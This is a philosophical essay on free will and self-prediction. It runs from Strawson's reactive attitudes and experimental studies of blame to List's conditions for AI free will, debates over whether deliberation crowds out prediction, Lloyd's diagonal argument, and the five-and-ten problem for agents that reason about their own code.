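In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson contrasted two attitudes to other people. Someone who takes the *participant attitude* to a colleague may resent him, thank him, forgive him or argue with him. Someone who takes the *objective attitude* sees him as a case to manage, treat, train or avoid. We usually switch to the objective attitude when a person is, for example, delirious or very young. When someone has an ordinary excuse, we keep the participant attitude. If the colleague trod on your foot because he didn't see it, you stop resenting the injury, but you still see him as someone you could resent.

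Sapolsky recommends taking something like the objective attitude to everyone. He wants society to restrain dangerous people without blaming them, as it keeps cars with faulty brakes off the road. *A Critical Review of Determined* answers that people, unlike cars, respond to what we expect of them. Most employees arrive on time, despite their differences in hormones and upbringing, because they know that others expect it. Fischer worries that Sapolsky's approach gives no reason to go on detaining a mass murderer who has sincerely reformed, but Sapolsky could accept that.

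Strawson denied that a complete causal explanation would force us to adopt the objective attitude. We adopt it towards some people because they are incapable of ordinary relationships, and determinism doesn't imply that everyone is. He also doubted that we could sustain it. Sapolsky seems to confirm this, since he says in the interview that he can think this way "for maybe five seconds at a time". According to the review, he also calls psychoanalysts "scumbags" for blaming schizophrenia on patients' mothers.

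But our inability to stop blaming people doesn't make blame fair. And if neuroscientists found that nobody's reasons affected what they did, all of us would lack a capacity that we assume people have when we take the participant attitude toward them. Strawson can't rule this out just by noting that most people are normal. He needs something like Fischer and Ravizza's account of what normal people can do.

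Understanding someone makes the objective attitude easier to take. A psychiatrist may know that her husband gets irritable when his blood sugar is low, and hand him a sandwich instead of arguing, but she can still be hurt that he forgot her birthday. Strawson discussed psychoanalysts, who suspend their ordinary reactions to a patient in the hope that other people won't need to.

### What explanations do to blame

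In *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything* (2004), Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen predicted that vivid information about the causes of crime would undermine people's belief in free will, and with it their support for retribution. Psychologists have tested parts of this prediction.

Monterosso, Royzman and Schwartz (2005), in *Explaining Away Responsibility*, gave college students and suburban residents short descriptions of people who had behaved badly. Each description included a partial explanation for the behaviour, either physiological, such as a chemical imbalance, or experiential, such as abusive parents. The researchers also varied how often people with that background behave the same way, and whether the threat of punishment deters them.

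Participants excused people more when the explanation for their behaviour was physiological, such as a chemical imbalance, than when it was experiential, such as an abusive childhood. Yet both are equally causes. With physiological explanations, participants were more likely to call the behaviour "automatic" and less likely to mention willpower or character. How uniformly the behaviour followed from its cause mattered less, which is surprising if people excuse an act because something determined it. Monterosso and colleagues suggest that physiological explanations reduce blame by leading people to think of causes that don't involve goals.

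The 2007 experiment by Nahmias, Coates and Kvaran compared two descriptions of determinism. In one, neuroscientists believe that chemical reactions and neural processes completely cause our decisions. In the other, psychologists believe that thoughts, desires and plans do. In both, earlier events going back to before we were born completely cause these things. People who read the neural version were much less willing to say that anyone is free or responsible. Since both versions were equally deterministic, determinism can't explain the difference. Nahmias thinks that people take the neural version to mean that their thoughts and desires make no difference to what they do. Malcolm drew the same conclusion about the man on the ladder, but it doesn't follow from the neural description.

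A 2014 study by Azim Shariff and colleagues raises the same issue. In it, reading about the mechanisms of the brain made people less inclined to punish. An article from New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) pointed out that if determinism causes this effect, reading about non-deterministic neuroscience should affect people differently.

Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter (2014) came closest to testing whether people think a choice is still free when somebody knows its mechanism. Students at Georgia State University read about Jill, who wears a brain-scanning cap for a month. Neuroscientists use her brain activity to predict all her decisions, including how she will vote, with perfect accuracy and before she is aware of making them. About 80% of the students thought such technology could exist one day, and 87% said Jill still voted of her own free will. Far fewer said so when the neuroscientists could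 also use the device to change her decisions. Most people seem to think a choice can be free even if a scientist can predict it from brain activity, provided the scientist doesn't control it.

The students may have been judging a less predictable Jill than the researchers intended. David Rose, Wesley Buckwalter and Shaun Nichols argued in 2017 that people who read such stories tend to assume that Jill could still have surprised the scientists.

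Biological explanations of a defendant's behavior seem to have only modest effects on judges and juries. Lisa Aspinwall and colleagues gave American judges a hypothetical case of a violent psychopath, and judges who also read a genetic and neural explanation of his psychopathy gave sentences that were 1.1 years shorter on average. When other researchers repeated the study with German judges, the explanation affected ratings of legal responsibility but not of moral responsibility or free will, and it didn't change the sentences. Sapolsky has explained defendants' brains to juries in 13 cases, most of them murder trials, and in 11 the jury convicted on every charge.

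### Free will in a program

If knowing the causes of a choice doesn't make it unfree, an engineer's knowledge of the code doesn't settle whether a program has free will. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) proposes the same three conditions for programs as for people. The system must be an intentional agent with something like beliefs and goals, have alternatives to choose from, and have beliefs and goals that make the difference to what it does.

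List argues that a correct description of a program's algorithm doesn't make it incorrect to describe the system as an agent. This answers a possible objection that a program is really just a mechanism, so talk of its goals is at best a useful shortcut. For example, a computer can be running a word processor while electricity flows through its chips, and a voter who is a mass of neurons can also have voted for the party whose policies she preferred.

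The condition about alternatives is the hardest for a deterministic program to meet. List thinks what is possible depends on the level of description. Suppose "the delivery robot is at a junction and both routes are open" covers 1,000 exact states of its memory. In 700 of them it will take route B, and in the other 300, route A. The broader description allows both outcomes, even though each exact state allows only one.

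This can seem like mere ignorance, since the second outcome appears only when we leave out details. List would say that whether the outcome is possible depends on which level best explains the behaviour, and that someone who knew the exact state could still use the broader description. But the robot is a difficult case for him, because what it wants and how long it believes each route will take belong to the same level as "agent" and "choice", and once we include them, only one route remains possible.

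List also denies free will to simple chess computers and thermostats, because we can easily explain them without mentioning choice. He would consider granting it to a system too complex to explain that way in practice. But engineers might later develop tools that made such an explanation practical, and it would be strange if this took away the system's free will. List can avoid this result because he treats the usefulness of describing something as an agent as evidence that it is one, not as what makes it one, so better tools would change only the evidence.

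In a footnote, he mentions a reason to hesitate even about the chess computer. If we have to refer to a program's objective to state the rule for its next move, our explanation may still involve choice. The robot's code is an example. To state its rule, the engineer must either list every possible pair of travel times or say that it compares the two routes and takes the quicker one.

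## Can an agent that knows its own mechanism still decide?

So far, the person who knows the mechanism has been an outsider, such as an engineer, a neuroscientist or a Martian. But an agent could also know its own mechanism. Suppose a woman is choosing between a job in Leeds and one in York, and a computer can simulate her brain faster than her brain works. On Monday, the computer shows her that she will choose Leeds on Friday. If she believes this, it is hard to see what she could still be doing when she weighs up the two jobs on Friday.

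In 1962 the philosopher Carl Ginet argued that decisions have no causes. If they did, he reasoned, people could sometimes work out their own decisions beforehand from those causes. But nobody can know what they will decide before they decide it, because deciding is how people come to know what they will do.

That conclusion is too strong, since a decision could have causes that everyone except the decider can work out. The premise about knowledge is also open to doubt. A man may be sure that he will decide to go to a concert if a friend invites him, and then hear that the friend is about to invite him. He seems to know what he will decide, although Ginet could say that he has already decided.

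According to *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis*, almost everyone in the debate agrees that people who deliberate must believe they are free, but they disagree about what this belief involves. Some philosophers, including Ginet, think it means believing that nothing has determined the choice. Others, including Dennett, think the options need only be open as far as the person knows, which could be true even if everything has a cause.

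### Telling people what they will choose

In 1960 the brain scientist Donald MacKay argued that people are never bound to accept a prediction of their own choice. Suppose a computer predicts a woman's choice from the state of her brain, then shows her the prediction. If she believes it, her brain changes state and the prediction is out of date. The programmers can allow for this by searching for a prediction that will be correct if she believes it. But if she doesn't believe the new prediction, it describes a brain state she isn't in, so she makes no mistake by rejecting it. A colleague who watches silently from the next room, however, would be wrong to reject an accurate prediction.

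Fink's *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* asks whether this kind of openness is in the world, in what people know, or in logic. MacKay thought it was logical. Logical openness requires no randomness in the woman's brain, and it can exist even if the colleague knows everything about her brain.

However, a change in her brain need not change her choice. If she hates York and the Leeds job pays twice as much, she may choose Leeds whether she believes the screen, disbelieves it or never looks at it. "You will choose Leeds" is true in all three cases, and she would be wrong to reject it. MacKay's argument works for a complete description of her brain, because that description has to include whether she believes it, but the argument works for her choice only if the choice depends on what she believes she will choose.

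David Velleman argued in 1989 that a person deciding between two options may be entitled to believe that she will take the first or that she will take the second. He thinks an intention is a belief that makes itself true. If a woman choosing between Leeds and York forms such a belief about Leeds, she takes Leeds, and the same holds for York. Her earlier evidence doesn't oblige her to believe one or the other, because forming either belief would give her evidence that it is true. Velleman calls this *epistemic freedom*. Earlier events may still have determined which belief she forms, and he thinks people mistake their epistemic freedom for an open future.

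This freedom exists only where the belief would make itself true, and a smoker who believes he has had his last cigarette may well be wrong. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* compares several accounts like Velleman's and finds it more promising to explain the feeling of freedom by what the person doesn't yet know.

### Betting on one's own choice

The philosopher Isaac Levi held that "deliberation crowds out prediction". In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out SELF-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz distinguishes a weak version of this claim from a strong one. On the weak version, which he attributes to Ginet among others, people who are choosing can't be certain which option they will take. On the strong version, they can't even think they are 70% likely to take a particular option.

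Levi's argument for the strong version relies on bets. If someone would pay up to £70 for a ticket that pays £100 if it rains, the usual measure says that they think rain is 70% likely. Suppose the Leeds job is worth £1,000 to the woman and the York job £600, and she can pay £90 for a ticket that pays £100 if she chooses Leeds. She now has four options:

| | Buys the ticket | Doesn't buy it |
|---|---|---|
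| Takes Leeds | £1,010 | £1,000 |
| Takes York | £510 | £600 |

Buying the ticket and taking Leeds is best, even if the ticket costs £99. At £100 she still loses nothing as long as she takes Leeds, so by the usual measure she is certain that she will take Leeds. But according to the weak version, that certainty means York is no longer an option for her. The same reasoning would remove the worse option from every choice, so principles of rational choice would never rule anything out. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Levi says his claim is that people who are deliberating shouldn't use such probabilities to work out what their options are worth, and that he never meant the probabilities are contradictory.

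Rabinowicz objects that the woman's willingness to take Leeds and buy the ticket doesn't show that she would buy the ticket on its own. If she had any doubt about taking Leeds, she could lose £100 by buying a £100 ticket and could never gain anything. He compares her to a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle, who is happy to swerve and accelerate but wouldn't accelerate unless he was sure he would swerve.

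Levi replies that taking Leeds with the ticket is one of her options, so she can't doubt that she would carry it out if she chose it. If she treats her choice of job as something that will merely happen, she has stopped deliberating. This seems right, but knowing that she could carry out a choice is different from knowing that she will make it.

The ticket also gives the woman a new reason to take Leeds, just as a cold thermometer cools a small cup of tea. But the tea still had a temperature beforehand. Rabinowicz concludes that bets are a poor measure of what people believe about their own choices, without denying that they have such beliefs. He designs a bet that avoids the problem. The woman agrees to either buy or sell the ticket, whichever the other person demands, and has no idea which it will be. This gives her no extra reason to take Leeds, and on one cautious rule for choosing under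 uncertainty, she should accept a price of £70 only if she thinks she is 70% likely to take Leeds. He admits that people seldom have no idea what the other person will demand.

Levi and Wolfgang Spohn also say that these probabilities would be useless, because people should choose the option they like best, however likely they are to choose it. Rabinowicz answers that a person can save time by not thinking hard about options they are unlikely to take. The probabilities also help explain why people waver. In one example, a man knows that Death, who is good at predicting people, is waiting for him in either Damascus or Aleppo. The more he leans towards Aleppo, the more likely it seems that Death is there, so he starts to lean towards Damascus, until the same reasoning turns him back towards Aleppo.

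James Joyce goes further and thinks people cannot decide without beliefs about what they will do. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) describes his model, which builds on Velleman's. The woman's confidence that she will choose Leeds rises as Leeds looks better to her, and when she is certain, she has decided. But Joyce agrees with Levi that "I will probably take Leeds, so I should" is bad reasoning. He also thinks she is entitled to ignore evidence about what she is likely to do while she deliberates. Liu and Price conclude that he and Levi disagree mostly about whether to call a half-formed intention a belief.

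Hájek (2016) rejects Levi's thesis outright in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, report Hájek's example of a man choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq. The man is sure that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, so if he can't say how likely he is to go there, he can't say how likely she is to worry either. Hájek also finds it odd that onlookers could estimate what a person will do when the person, who has better evidence, couldn't.

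Liu and Price answer with a story about Miss Marple, who was 75% confident that the butler did it until she found new evidence at lunch. While she thinks it over, the 75% is out of date and she has no new figure yet. They also think that someone asked to predict his own choice can answer only by deciding. If a landlady asks a guest whether he wants toast, and then whether he expects to order toast today, her second question just repeats her first.

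This shows why the guest shouldn't decide by studying his own habits, but it doesn't rule out his knowing them. People often say things like "I'll probably have toast, but I'm still thinking", and that seems coherent. So the strong version looks too strong. The more plausible point, which Joyce also accepts, is that a person's estimate of what they will do isn't a reason to do it.

### A program that does the opposite

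Computer scientists have a more exact argument about self-prediction. Suppose the engineer programs the delivery robot to query a predictor at each junction about which route it will take, and then to take the other one. The predictor has the robot's complete code, but any answer it gives the robot will be wrong, because the robot takes B if the answer is "A" and A if the answer is "B".

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that a free agent's choice may sometimes be unpredictable even with full information and no randomness. The contrary robot, which does B when told it will do A, is an example only for predictions that it hears. The predictor can send "A" to the robot and, at the same moment, send "B" to the engineer, who then knows exactly what the robot will do.

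Takács concludes from the paradox of self-prediction that there can be no omniscient predictor and that determinism is self-contradictory. Neither conclusion follows from this case. The robot's code and the answer it receives completely determine its route. The case rules out only a predictor that always tells this robot the truth about its next turn.

Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, applies the argument to anything that decides by a process a computer could simulate, which he thinks includes people. If a predictor is itself a program, a decider can run its own copy and do the opposite of what it predicts. Lloyd imagines a numbered list of all deciders that answer yes-or-no questions within a time limit, where silence counts as "no". Suppose a program could fill in all their answers in a table that begins like this:

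| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **Yes** | No | No |
| Decider 2 | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| Decider 3 | No | No | **Yes** |
| Contrary decider | No | Yes | No |

The contrary decider uses the program to look up the answers in bold and gives the opposite of each. It differs from decider 1 on question 1, from decider 2 on question 2, and so on, so it can't be on the list. The list contains every decider that answers in time, so the contrary decider must sometimes miss the time limit, because the program it relies on is too slow. Any program that correctly predicts every decider must therefore sometimes take longer than the deciders do.

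*Free agency and determinism* (2021) also points out that a program can still predict every decision eventually if the decisions have a time limit. Without a limit, no program can predict them all, even in principle, because Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

Lloyd thinks people feel free, even if their brains are deterministic, because they can't in general know what they will decide without going through a process that takes at least as long as deciding.

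Lloyd proves that no single prediction method is fast enough for every decider, but some decisions are still easy to predict. For example, a program that counts to a trillion and then always answers "yes" takes a while to run, but anyone who reads its code can predict the answer immediately. Lloyd accepts that many decisions are predictable, but he also says that predicting a decision takes, on average, at least as much effort as making it, which his proof doesn't show.

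The proof also measures time in steps of calculation rather than seconds, so an outsider with a faster computer can finish first. Lloyd agrees that a neuroscientist might predict a woman's decision before she knows it herself. He also recalls that at a restaurant in Santa Fe, he used to study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, but always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife had known he would.

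### The five-and-ten problem

A program that reasons about its own code can run into trouble even if it isn't designed to be contrary. *Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys the difficulties of agents that are part of the world they reason about. A standard example is the *five-and-ten problem*, in which an agent that knows its own code can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It looks for a proof of how much it gets if it takes each bill, then takes the one that is worth more according to the proof.

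This agent can end up with the $5. Let S be the statement "If I take the five, I get $5, and if I take the ten, I get $0." In standard logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever the part after "if" is false. The argument then goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose the agent finds a proof of S.
2. It takes the five, because $5 is more than $0.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true. It doesn't take the ten, so the second half counts as true as well.
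4. The agent can follow steps 1 to 3, so it can prove that if there is a proof of S, then S is true.
5. By a result in logic called *Löb's theorem*, a system that can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true" can also prove S.
6. So the agent can prove S, and it takes the five.

The argument assumes that the agent finds this proof before it finds a more sensible one. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that some versions build the agent to look for S. But *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that acts on any valid proof that an action is best, and a malicious program that gives it a valid proof that leads it to choose badly.

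Everything the agent has proved is true. Since it doesn't take the ten, "if I take the ten, I get $0" is true in the logician's sense, and so is "if I take the ten, I get a million dollars". In the same sense, a man who isn't going to jump out of a window can truthfully say that if he jumps he will fly, but this gives him no reason to jump. The agent needed to know what *would* happen if it took the ten.

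The agent's exact code allows only one action, so it doesn't specify what the world would be like if the same agent did something else. McCarthy meant his simplified models of a machine to deal with the same difficulty.

The usual repair is to add a rule. Before it compares the bills, the agent looks for a proof that it won't take one of them, and if it finds such a proof, it immediately takes that bill. Programmers sometimes call this "playing chicken with the universe". The agent can easily prove that it gets $10 if it takes the ten. If it also proved S, which says that taking the ten brings $0, it could prove that it doesn't take the ten. But the new rule would then make it take the ten, so step 2 fails. If the agent's methods prove only truths, it will never find a proof of S. It finds the ordinary proof that the ten is worth more, and takes the ten.

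The repair works by keeping the agent from proving what it will do before it does it. Its programmers can still prove from the same code that it will take the ten, if they assume that its methods prove only truths. The agent can't use their proof because, by Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove that assumption about itself.

The ordinary delivery robot avoids the five-and-ten problem because it chooses a route by comparing travel times, without first predicting which route it will take. An agent can therefore choose well without predicting its own choice, and the problem arises only when it uses facts about that choice to evaluate its options.

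### Ignorance that ends with the decision

The agent with the two bills knows its mechanism but not yet the result, which it learns by deciding. So even if an agent that knows its own code has to be ignorant of something in order to decide, this doesn't support the ignorance thesis. People are also especially willing to say "I've decided" just after deciding, when they already know what they will do.

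Other people need not share the agent's ignorance. While the woman is still deciding between Leeds and York, her colleague may already know which she will choose. That knowledge doesn't interfere with the woman's thinking, and on compatibilist accounts it doesn't in itself make her less free. The Martians who can predict everyone on Earth would likewise have to deliberate about their own plans.

Even this ignorance may not always be necessary. Suppose the woman believes the screen's prediction on Monday. If she never thinks about the jobs again and signs the Leeds contract on Friday because the computer predicted she would, she has let the prediction take the place of a decision. But suppose she goes through the arguments anyway, and would choose York if York came out better. If Leeds comes out better, as she expected, she still seems to have decided, much as someone who already trusts the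 answer in the back of a textbook can still work out the sum.
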